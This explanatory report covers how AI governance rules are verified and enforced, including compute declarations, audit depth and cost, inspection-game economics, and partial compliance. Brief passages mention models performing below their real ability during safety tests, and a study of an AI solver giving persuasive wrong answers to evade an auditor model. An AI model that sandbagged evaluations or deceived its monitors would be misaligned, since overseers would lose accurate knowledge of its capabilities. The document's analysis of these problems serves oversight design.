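# Verification and enforcement of AI rules: design, cost and partial compliance

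## What verification and enforcement consist of, and what counts as a cost

In AI governance, verification means checking whether a company or a state is following a rule about how it builds or uses AI. Enforcement means responding to a breach by ordering a correction, imposing a fine, cutting off access to a market or to computing power, or, between states, withdrawing from the agreement. Most of these rules concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Many of the rules depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run a model. Developers know far more about their own systems than outsiders do, and they compete with each other, so a developer's claim that it follows a rule is weak evidence. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a group of independent scientists concluded that self-reporting does not replace outside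 checks.

Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for training compute, while evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) both make this distinction. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a combination of the two, in which outsiders with access to non-public information check a company's claims and measure its practices against a standard. Monitoring is narrower, and in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) it means detecting what computing power is being used for.

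### From rule to response

A simple rule might prohibit releasing any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train until it has undergone a safety test. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach that threshold, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months. Activity on this scale is hard to hide completely, which is one reason so many proposals start from compute.

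Verification begins with a declaration. In the scheme set out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a party called the Prover declares which large groups of chips it owns and what it ran on them, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential. A second party, the Verifier, checks the declaration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a variant in which the developer notifies its government before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips confirms the notice before granting access.

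Next comes the check. A developer that wanted to release a large model untested would have four ways of doing it, and Baker and colleagues set a separate task for the Verifier against each:

- report the training run falsely, for instance as 9 × 10²⁵ operations when it took 2 × 10²⁶;
- report the run truthfully and hope that nobody notices the missing test;
- train the model in unreported hours on chips that the Verifier knows about;
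- train it in a data centre that the Verifier has never heard of.

In compute accounting, the checker looks for unreported hours by comparing all the chip-hours a company could have used with the uses it reports. A rational cheat picks the route least likely to be discovered, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose the checks would catch 90% of false reports, skipped tests and unreported hours, but only 20% of hidden data centres. A determined cheat would then have close to a 20% chance of being caught, and further spending on the other three checks would barely raise it. However, Baker and colleagues note that a developer might combine small violations across several routes.

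The check produces a finding of compliance, a finding of breach, or an inconclusive result. Inconclusive results are likely because many methods rely on random samples and approximate measurements, which make a small violation hard to tell from noise. A finding can also be wrong. A false alarm is a finding of breach against a party that complied, and a missed breach is a finding of compliance for a party that broke the rule.

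The last step is the response. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity: asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks on a narrow point, requiring a temporary pause of the chips in question, or imposing a partial penalty. Refusing to cooperate can itself count as a breach. Different bodies can handle inspections and penalties. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities, but it mainly refers apparent breaches to states and leaves the penalty to them.

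### What a checker can look at, and on whose authority

Checkers can examine four things: chips and data centres, models, company records, and people. Chips and data centres are physical, countable and concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. But a power meter on a chip cannot show whether the model running there is dangerous. To judge that, a checker needs the model itself, and even then the model may perform below its real ability during a test. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) makes the general case against relying on behaviour alone. Company procedures and records show whether staff followed the company's published safety process. People can provide evidence through interviews and whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues consider these methods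 the closest to ready because they need no new technology, but their strength depends on how many people know of a breach and how loyal those people are.

The authority to verify and enforce rules varies with the setting. A state that regulates companies can demand records and impose fines. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's 2025 frontier AI law as one under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. States that monitor each other under a treaty have no such authority, and the government being monitored may help conceal a breach. Under voluntary promises, the company decides how much access the checker gets. Six US companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor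 model safety’*. Anthropic, one of the six, went further in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, promising embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

### The kinds of cost

The most visible cost is the regulator's budget for staff, equipment and tests, which taxpayers fund unless the law recovers it through fees. Companies also pay for auditors, their own staff's time and the compute for tests. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI paid for about $400,000 of model usage when the evaluation organisation METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This saves public money, but an auditor who depends on the company's money may hesitate to displease it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the field to find other ways of paying auditors.

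Delay hurts the company, which loses sales while it waits, and customers who would have used the product. Monitoring devices or cryptographic protections can slow the machines that run a model, so the owner gets less work from the same chips. Checks can also expose secrets, because a checker who sees training methods or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could leak them to a rival or a foreign government. These harms and the company's spending together make up the burden of a check.

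Attempts to limit exposure can shift the cost to others. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR deep access but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that it would not help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

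Errors also cost money. A false alarm hurts the company that complied and damages the regulator's credibility. A missed breach hurts the people the rule was meant to protect and the competitors who spent money to obey it. The money and experts used for verification could also have done other work. Few people can competently test a frontier model, so a month they spend on one audit is unavailable for another audit or for safety research, and the people who lose out may never know. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without restraint could concentrate information and power in the hands of those who run it, a risk that is harder to price.

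### A ledger for the example rule

The table shows these costs for a single model release under three checks. In a document review, the regulator reads the company's declaration and test report. In the shorter audit, outsiders test the model remotely for a few weeks. In the longer one, they spend months working with internal records and staff. The audit fees are based on rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues of $300,000 to $600,000 for the shorter audit and $1 million or more for the longer one. All the other numbers are illustrative assumptions: five releases in 100 break the rule, an undetected breach does $100 million of harm, and the three checks catch 10%, 50% and 70% of breaches, respectively.

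| Cost per release ($ million) | Who bears it | Document review | Audit of a few weeks | Audit of several months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the check | Regulator or company | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Staff time and delay | Company and its customers | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Risk of leaked secrets | Company | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| False alarms | Company and regulator | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Missed breaches | The public | 4.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
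| Total | | 4.70 | 3.75 | 5.00 |

Document review is by far the cheapest check to run, but it misses nine breaches in ten, so the shorter audit costs less overall once the harm from undetected breaches is counted. The longer audit catches the most breaches but has the highest total cost. This ranking depends on how much harm an undetected breach is assumed to do. With the other numbers unchanged, document review has the lowest total cost if that harm is below about $53 million, and the longer audit does if it is above $225 million. Disagreements about how deeply to check therefore often come from disagreements about how dangerous an untested model would be.

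The parties also face different totals. A company that pays for the check but bears no responsibility for the harm faces totals of roughly 0.20, 1.25 and 3.50, and will prefer document review however great the danger to others. The calculation leaves out slower machines, because none of these checks involves the chips, and the work the experts would otherwise have done. It also assumes a fixed rate of breaches, although a company that expects to get caught has less reason to cheat.

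### Why depth and burden rise together

Verification depth is how much the checker can see and test. For each additional item, someone at the company has to hand it over and someone qualified has to interpret it, and the risk of a leak grows. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and the higher levels cost more but depend less on the company's honesty. At "limited assurance", the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. "Moderate assurance" can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results if nobody is actively deceiving the auditor. "High assurance" takes years of continuous access, at perhaps several million dollars annually, and should reveal most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. "Very high assurance" would withstand deliberate deception through hardware inspections and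 unannounced visits, but Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible in January 2026.

Better technology can weaken the link. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other, so a checker could test a model without seeing its weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic have tried such a setup, but only on small systems outside commercial use, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the protection would hold against every state. Automation should also cut labour costs, although Brundage and colleagues expect that rising stakes may justify spending the savings on more thorough tests.

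Better targeting is the other way to save money. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which exempts smaller users. Brundage and colleagues would check things more often the faster they change. They would review how a company is run every six or twelve months, review each major release, and monitor live products automatically. Targeting saves money without reducing safety only if the criteria that trigger checks identify the dangerous cases.

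### Verifying a rule and making anyone safer

The trigger in the example, a size threshold, can miss models that advance the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even if a regulator confirmed the figures for those models, the rule would not require them to be tested. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that efficiency gains might have this effect.

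Anthropic now proposes a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would raise costs for smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. The two positions do not conflict on the facts, since a lower threshold covers a larger number of capable models and may also cover more small firms. Measures other than compute have their own problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses limits on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. That score does not reflect the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

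The safety test itself can also be flawed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with a budget of fewer than 30 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. A regulator who confirmed that a developer had run this test on a smaller budget would have verified compliance correctly but been wrongly reassured. More inspectors would not fix a weak test or a badly chosen threshold. Baker and colleagues treat whether a technical rule serves its purpose as a separate analysis.

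### The kinds of evidence

Economic theory can show how inspections and penalties interact, but its results depend on assumptions about what each party knows and wants. Design studies work out whole systems on paper. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe still need to be built or stress-tested, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make verification much harder. Laboratory tests measure slowdowns and error rates, but usually without an adversary who has billions of dollars at stake. Audits inside companies are closer to real conditions, but the companies have agreed to them and helped set the terms. Krywko also reports, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that the systems are changing faster than the methods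 for evaluating them. AI laws in operation are young, and an absence of penalties may mean either that companies comply or that nobody is checking. Older inspection regimes offer decades of evidence on budgets and disputes, but they cover objects such as warheads, which are much harder to copy than AI models. Cost estimates are the least settled. For hardware-based checks between states, estimates from experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board range from tens of millions of dollars and two years of work to "total impossibility".

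## Theory: how often to inspect and how heavily to punish

A regulator can reduce breaches by inspecting more often or by raising the penalty. Economists have studied the choice between the two since the 1960s, first for ordinary crime and recently for AI.

### When a breach pays

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. For a company that weighs only money, four quantities matter: the gain from the breach (g), the share of cases the regulator inspects (p), the chance that an inspection finds an existing breach (d), and the fine (F). Breaking the rule pays when

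g > p × d × F.

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $180 million by skipping a required safety test and reaching the market before a rival. An inspection finds half of such breaches, so d is 0.5. With a fine of $1.8 billion, inspecting one release in five gives an expected fine of $180 million, which cancels the gain. With a fine of $1 million, the ceiling per violation in California's 2025 frontier AI law, the expected fine is only $500,000 even if the regulator inspects every release, so no inspection rate deters the developer. If the regulator also confiscated the gain from every breach it found, half of the breaches would still go unnoticed, and the average profit from cheating would be about $89.5 million.

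Only the product of p and d matters in this condition, so a regulator can choose between shallow checks on everyone and deep checks on a few. At the $1.8 billion fine, a document review that finds 10% of breaches deters only if the regulator reviews every release. An audit of several months that finds 70% deters if the regulator audits one release in seven. With the running costs assumed earlier for each check, reviewing every release costs $50,000 per release, while auditing one in seven costs an average of about $143,000 per release. Document review is cheaper, but the regulator can't compensate for a lower d by inspecting more often, because it already reviews every release. A company that plans to break the rule can also write misleading documents, which would push d well below 10%.

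Becker also argued that a society should tolerate the number of offences that minimises its total loss, which includes the net damage from offences and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Preventing the last few breaches may cost more than the harm they do. For a company that cares only about average profit, doubling the fine deters exactly as much as doubling the inspection rate and is usually much cheaper. However, Becker noted that people with judicial experience tend to think the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment.

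### When neither side can commit

Becker's condition assumes that policy fixes the inspection rate. In practice, a regulator reacts to what it finds and may cut back on inspections that turn up nothing. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) analyses this as an inspection game, in which the two sides choose at the same time and neither can commit in advance. In the table, c is the cost of an inspection and B is the regulator's benefit from catching a breach. Rauhut and Junker assume that inspecting an offender always reveals the breach, but the factor d allows for misses.

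| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Company breaks the rule | Company: g − dF; regulator: dB − c | Company: g; regulator: 0 |
| Company complies | Company: 0; regulator: −c | Company: 0; regulator: 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable if the fine is large enough to deter a company that expects inspection (dF > g) and inspections are worth making against a known offender (dB > c). If the regulator always inspected, the company would comply, which would make the inspections a waste of money, but if the regulator then stopped inspecting, the company would break the rule. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

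The company is indifferent when its gain equals the expected fine, g = pdF, so the inspection rate settles at p = g/(dF). The regulator is indifferent when the expected benefit of an inspection equals its cost, vdB = c, where v is the share of companies that break the rule, so the violation rate settles at v = c/(dB).

Suppose the same company faces the $1.8 billion fine, an inspection costs $450,000, and the regulator values catching a violation at $9 million. The regulator then inspects 20% of releases, and 10% of releases break the rule. If the fine doubled to $3.6 billion, every company would comply at the old inspection rate, so inspectors would find nothing. The regulator would then cut inspections until breaking the rule became tempting again, at an inspection rate of 10%. The violation rate would still be 10%, because the fine does not appear in the formula for v.

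Higher fines therefore reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged, which is known as the paradox of penalties. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) describes the general pattern, in which each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. Violations fall if inspections become cheaper or more accurate, or if the regulator values catching violations more. Halving the cost of an inspection would cut the violation rate to 5%, and raising d to 0.75 would cut it to about 7%. The higher fine still saves money, because the regulator inspects half as often with the same violation rate.

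Much depends on what B includes. In this game the regulator gains from catching offenders but gets no credit for companies that comply because they fear inspection. This roughly describes an agency whose budget depends on the number of breaches it finds. An agency that cares about preventing breaches would prefer not to be in this game at all.

### Announcing the rate in advance

A regulator can avoid this problem by committing to an inspection rate before companies decide whether to comply. If it announces that it will inspect 21% of releases, and companies believe it, the expected fine for a violation is $189 million and complying is the better choice. The inspection rate rises by only one percentage point, but the violation rate drops from 10% to zero. If each undetected breach does $100 million of harm, as in the earlier ledger, this prevents about $9 million of expected harm per release.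 As long as the regulator keeps to the rate it announces, it can also double the fine and halve its inspections without causing new breaches.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and argue that it applies naturally to inspections. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended it to inspections that can produce false alarms. They conclude that the inspected party still complies when it knows the procedures in advance, under assumptions they regard as reasonable.

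A promise to inspect is hard to keep. Once everybody complies, each inspection costs money and finds nothing, so the regulator is tempted to skip some and hope that nobody notices. Industry bodies that police their own members face a similar temptation. According to *Self-regulation and meta-regulation*, which supports its model with experiments, they may announce stricter checks than they carry out. The paper proposes a fairly light remedy, in which the government verifies that the body does what it announced. For AI, a legislature could set a minimum number of audits and have someone outside the agency choose the companies at random.

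Commitment also assumes that the regulator moves first. *Commitment versus Flexibility* considers the case in which the regulator responds after seeing an offence that is visible and hard to reverse. Publishing the weights of an untested model would be such an offence, because others can copy them at once. The regulator then has to decide whether to punish a company for something that punishment cannot undo, and a company that doubts the regulator will do so may go ahead.

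### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments only partly support the paradox. Rauhut and Junker had 196 people play a version of the inspection game for 30 rounds at the University of Leipzig. Half of the players could steal money from each other, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft earned 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points for half of the session and 25 for the rest. According to the theory, the inspection rate should have been 83% under the mild punishment and 20% under the harsh one, and the theft rate should have been 50% under both.

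Harsher punishment did reduce inspections, but by less than predicted. It also reduced theft, which the theory rules out, and this effect was larger than the effect on inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people reason imperfectly about their opponents. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also drops the assumption of perfect rationality. It models limited numbers of citizens and inspectors whose behaviour evolves over time, and attributes the paradox to the static analysis. Frontier developers employ lawyers and economists, so they may calculate better than students in a laboratory, but it is unclear whether they come close to perfect rationality.

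Companies also have to know how likely they are to get caught. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) tested this in *Opening the Black Box* with 675 participants in groups of three. One member, the enforcer, chose the chance of detection. Another, who knew the sanction but not that chance, could take 1,500 points intended for charity. When people set the sanctions deliberately, enforcers chose higher detection rates alongside higher sanctions, whereas the inspection game predicts lower rates. But the potential takers expected about the same chance of detection whatever the sanction. Raising a statutory maximum is therefore unlikely to make companies expect more inspections, and a regulator that wants them to should publish its inspection rate.

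There is less evidence on commitment. *Regulation of Pollution in the Laboratory* (Cochard, Le Gallo and Franckx, 2015) compared random inspections with a scheme in which the agency could measure overall pollution before deciding whom to inspect. Measuring first improved efficiency, but by less than expected when the agency could secretly go back on its announced inspection rate. Polluters reacted differently to the lack of commitment under the two schemes, so the experiment does not give a single figure for the value of a credible promise.

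### Why fines cannot rise without limit

If fines are cheap to collect and inspections are expensive, the obvious policy is to inspect very rarely and impose enormous fines. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied the limits of this policy.

One limit on fines is what the company can pay. A start-up with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than $50 million. If an inspection finds half of all breaches, the start-up's expected fine is at most $25 million, which will not outweigh a gain of $180 million. Required insurance would help, as would penalizing individual executives or cutting off the company's access to computing power.

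Some harms are also too large for any fine. To make a company bear the full expected cost of its breaches, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the chance that the company will pay it. If that chance is 10%, the fine is $1 billion for $100 million of harm and $500 billion for $50 billion of harm, which would bankrupt almost any developer. Even a company that could pay could not compensate people who had died. For harms of this size, checks before release are more useful than penalties afterwards.

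Very high fines for small breaches can encourage large ones. If a late report and an untested release both carry a $1.8 billion fine, a company that has already missed the reporting deadline has less reason to run the test. Penalties therefore need to rise with the seriousness of the breach, so fines for minor breaches must stay well below the maximum.

False alarms set another limit. Suppose that 2% of inspections wrongly find a breach at a company that complied. With a 20% inspection rate and a $1.8 billion fine, an honest company expects to pay $7.2 million per release in wrongful fines. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a company that complies can still be fined. The regulator would have to raise its inspection rate to about 21% to make up for this. Larger fines may also lead companies to spend more on hiding evidence, which lowers d and offsets part of the added deterrence.

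### Choosing which reports to audit

So far the regulator has inspected at random, but it can use the companies' own reports to decide where to inspect. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a firm that knows its own earnings and an investor who can learn them only through a costly audit. Under the best fixed rule, the investor audits only when the firm reports low earnings and asks to pay less. Otherwise the firm pays a constant amount. This resembles ordinary debt, where a lender examines the books only if the borrower defaults.

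The rule works because all unaudited reports lead to the same payment, so a firm gains nothing by choosing one over another. A report triggers an audit if and only if it would lower the firm's payment.

A rule that requires a safety test above 10²⁶ operations has a similar structure. A company has little reason to overstate its training compute, so a regulator can usually accept a report above the threshold and ask for the test results. It should direct its audits of compute at reports below the threshold, which excuse the company from testing. The audits should include reports far below the threshold, because a company that cheats could report any number below it. The drawback is that these audits burden companies that reported truthfully and are exempt, many of them small.

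Townsend also showed that auditing low reports at random can be better for both sides than auditing all of them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calculates how such random audits should vary with the report. In the simplest case, the audit probability equals the benefit of a false report divided by the penalty. With a penalty of $100 million, a false report that saves $10 million requires a 10% audit rate, and one that saves $40 million requires 40%. At these rates, no false report has a positive expected profit. The regulator in this model commits to its rates in advance, and Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help it, so the paradox of penalties does not arise.

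Both models assume that an audit always reveals a false report. Townsend states this explicitly, and in Das and colleagues' model the regulator collects the penalty whenever it audits a misreport. Checks on AI are rarely that reliable. If an audit finds only half of the false reports, the audit rates in the example have to double to 20% and 80%, and a lie that saves more than $50 million would be profitable even if the regulator audited everyone.

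### Random audits, risk-based audits and repetition

A single round of audits can miss a breach because the auditors looked elsewhere or because they looked and failed to see it. Repetition helps with both. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the chance of catching a continuing offender at least once as

1 − (1 − dm/n)^c,

where the regulator inspects m of n companies in each cycle and c now stands for the number of audit cycles. With 20 companies, eight inspections per cycle and a detection rate of 0.8, the chance is 32% in one cycle and 69% after three.

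The formula assumes that each cycle has an independent chance of catching a breach. If the auditors keep using a method that cannot detect certain breaches, later cycles add less than the formula implies. Suppose the 0.8 means that the method always misses 20% of breaches and finds the other 80% whenever the auditors look. Three cycles then catch 63%, and no number of cycles can catch more than 80%. Changing the method between cycles may help more than adding another cycle.

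The number of audits needed also depends on how common failures are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing individual components, experiments and changes in automated AI research. If 25% of items would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 1% would fail, the same chance requires 459 audits. The proposal therefore lets auditors follow warning signs, such as data suggesting that no human reviewed a change, but keeps some audits random so that the company can track trends. Random audits also protect against a company that learns which warning signs to avoid.

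Regulators can also treat past behaviour as a warning sign. The economist Winston Harrington devised a scheme that moves companies caught in a breach to a group with a different inspection rate and fine. Companies may comply even when inspections are rare, because they value a place in the lightly inspected group. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the scheme in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Bounded rationality again explained the difference.

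Timing also matters, because a company that knows the date of an audit can behave well only on that date. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates 12 rounds of reporting under several schedules, including a single audit, an audit every third round and four audits at random. In one variant, the company knows how the auditor picks the random rounds but not which rounds were picked. This is compatible with the argument for commitment, since a regulator can publish its inspection rate and keep the dates secret. Another variant flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 observations, so that a company cannot avoid scrutiny by supplying too little data.

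### Game-theoretic models of AI auditing

Recent theoretical models apply these ideas directly to AI and relax the assumption of perfect detection. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) study laws that give people a right to have their data deleted. Removing a person's data from a trained model, known as machine unlearning, makes the model somewhat worse, so its operator has an incentive to do it less thoroughly. The auditor runs several statistical tests and imposes a fine and a correction order if the model fails any of them. The less thoroughly the operator removes the data, the more likely the tests are to detect the violation.

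In this model the auditor can sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase, because the operator cuts more corners and becomes easier to catch. The more important result is that announcing the intensity of audits in advance is more cost-effective than keeping it secret. In experiments with real data, announcing it raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the operator's by up to 75% over an existing benchmark. The auditor's payoff is a score that combines several goals, so the first figure does not mean a 25-fold saving in money. The advantage of announcing audits agrees with the older theory of inspector leadership. The calculation requires both sides to know how detection depends on the number of tests, which is more realistic for a well-defined statistical property than for a safety process.

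*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to two AI models that train together. One model, the solver, answers questions and can gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer. The other, the auditor, decides whether to check. As in the standard game, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium auditing rate and leaves the rate of bad answers unchanged. If the auditor gains 10 points for each catch and loses 1 for each check, the solver misbehaves 10% of the time. If the auditor also loses 2 points for each false accusation, it is less willing to check, and the solver misbehaves 25% of the time.

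Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards during training instead of keeping them constant. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, this reduced false claims on programming tasks by up to 52%. The experiment suggests that adjusting incentives can keep behaviour away from a bad equilibrium. The method transfers more easily to automated monitoring inside a company than to public law, because a legislature cannot revise its fines after every few hundred decisions.

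In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator that can only test a model from outside can keep violators out of the market and compliant companies in. Companies pay to enter and earn more or less depending on their test results, so a company that expects to fail stays away. Singh and colleagues prove that the regulator can do both only if every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing.

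Many sensible rules do not meet this condition. Suppose a model must score at least 0.7 on each of two tests. One model scores 0.9 and 0.6, another scores 0.6 and 0.9, and both fail. A company that sends each user to one of the two at random scores 0.75 on both tests and passes, although neither model has improved. The regulator can prohibit such mixtures, but some honest companies would produce the same test results and lose their access to the market. This problem comes from the rule's design, and neither higher fines nor more inspections would solve it.

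### If the company pays the auditor, or nobody knows the detection rate

Most of these models assume that the person who finds a breach reports it, which is doubtful when the company pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats reporting as a separate probability. It assumes a reporting rate of zero when the reviewer and the reviewed are the same, rising to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 as the reviewer becomes more independent. These rates were not measured, but they illustrate how much can depend on the auditor's independence. In the formulas above, the reporting rate multiplies d.

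The table applies these rates to the company with a $180 million gain and a $1.8 billion fine. The last column uses the earlier values for the cost of an inspection and the benefit of catching a violation.

| Auditor | Chance that an inspection exposes a breach | Inspection rate needed to deter | Violation rate if the regulator cannot commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 50%, reports all | 0.50 | 20% | 10% |
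| Finds 50%, reports 90% | 0.45 | 22% | 11% |
| Finds 50%, reports 60% | 0.30 | 33% | 17% |
| Finds 20%, reports 60% | 0.12 | 83% | 42% |
| Reports nothing | 0 | No rate is enough | 100% |

Commitment remains useful in every row except the last, so announcing inspections is still worthwhile with a moderately compromised auditor, but the required inspection rates no longer hold. Higher fines may also make the auditor less reliable, because a company facing a $1.8 billion penalty would pay a great deal for silence, while the auditor earns perhaps $450,000 from the audit. Agarwal and colleagues recall an older proposal to reward enforcers so well that collusion is no longer profitable. Having a public body choose and pay the auditor would remove the most direct pressure on it.

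A regulator that relies on others to inspect may be unable to tell whether they are trying. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees only how many offenders its agent catches. In this model, a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence because it lowers the maximum monitoring effort the authority can get from its agent.

Even with an honest auditor, audit results are hard to interpret if the detection rate, d, is unknown. Suppose 100 random audits find five breaches. If audits find half of all breaches, about 10% of companies are cheating, but if they find a tenth, about 50% are. A regulator that believes 10% are cheating when 50% are will inspect far too little, and companies may know their chances of escaping detection better than the regulator does. The cautious response is to set the inspection rate for the lowest plausible value of d, but in the running example,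 if d is below 0.1, even inspecting every release would not deter cheating. A regulator could estimate d by planting known breaches and counting how many the auditors find, although a planted breach may be easier to find than one a company has worked hard to hide.

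## Theory: what happens when compliance is partial

In an inspection game, a company either follows a rule or breaks it, and the regulator can fine the company. In real regimes, some developers stay outside the rule, others follow only part of it, and it is often unclear from the evidence who has complied.

### Outsiders, partial compliers and unclear evidence

Suppose ten developers each cause one serious accident a decade, and a testing rule cuts that to 0.2 for each developer that obeys it. If all ten obey, the rule prevents eight accidents a decade. If one ignores the rule, it prevents 7.2, so most of the benefit remains. But the developer that ignores the rule may also win customers from competitors while they are testing. If its accidents double as a result, the rule prevents only 6.2.

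Restraint can therefore be worthwhile without everybody taking part. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which survived although several states stayed outside and some of them acquired or sought nuclear weapons. They suspect that treaties have a tipping point, at which too many defections, or one by a major player, would make them collapse. Pressure on outsiders makes most sense near that point. For example, Japan agreed not to opt out of an international ban on ivory trading after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other members threatened to move their next meeting away from Kyoto. Alternatively, a smaller group can leave reluctant parties out and agree on stricter rules.

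When a party follows only part of a rule, the harm depends on which part it breaks. A developer that tests its model properly but files the report late does little harm, but one that reports on time and skips the hardest test may do almost as much harm as a developer outside the rules, and is harder to notice. The right response also depends on why the party broke the rule, since a fine does not help a company that lacks the staff to run the test.

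When evidence is unclear, a regulator that assumes guilt will punish some companies that complied, while one that waits for proof gives violators more time. The sensible response is to gather more evidence if there is time.

### How fast cheating must be found

Consider two rivals that have promised each other not to train models above a certain size. A rival that cheats gains g per period until the other side finds out and responds, T periods later. From then on it loses l per period compared with continued restraint, because the other side resumes the race or imposes sanctions. Each rival values the next period at δ times the present one, with δ below 1. The total gain from cheating is

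g(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) = g(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ),

and the total loss is

l(δ^T + δ^(T+1) + …) = lδ^T/(1 − δ).

Compliance pays when the loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

δ^T ≥ g/(g + l).

With g = 3, l = 1 and δ = 0.95, the right side is 0.75. Since 0.95^5 is about 0.77 and 0.95^6 is about 0.74, the response must come within five periods. The table shows how this limit changes.

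| Gain per period (g) | Loss per period (l) | Weight on the next period (δ) | Latest response that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 periods |
| 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 9 periods |
| 6 | 1 | 0.95 | 3 periods |
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 periods |

If discovery is random, a constant chance of about 16% per period is enough to deter violations in the first row. The formula also assumes that the punishment never ends. If it is finite, it has to last four periods when the response comes after one period, and 41 periods when the response comes after five. Slow detection therefore requires long penalties that governments may not be willing to maintain.

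Checking more often makes T shorter but costs more. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of most of their methods rises roughly in proportion to their speed, so monthly checks would cost about three times as much as quarterly ones. Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff could also notice an unapproved training run early, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes. But T includes the time governments take to decide what to do, so finding a breach a few hours sooner achieves little if they deliberate for weeks.

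Larger and longer penalties raise l, especially if they remove something the cheat cannot replace, such as its supply of advanced chips. The other side can also keep staff and computing power ready, so it can resume development quickly and reduce the cheat's advantage.

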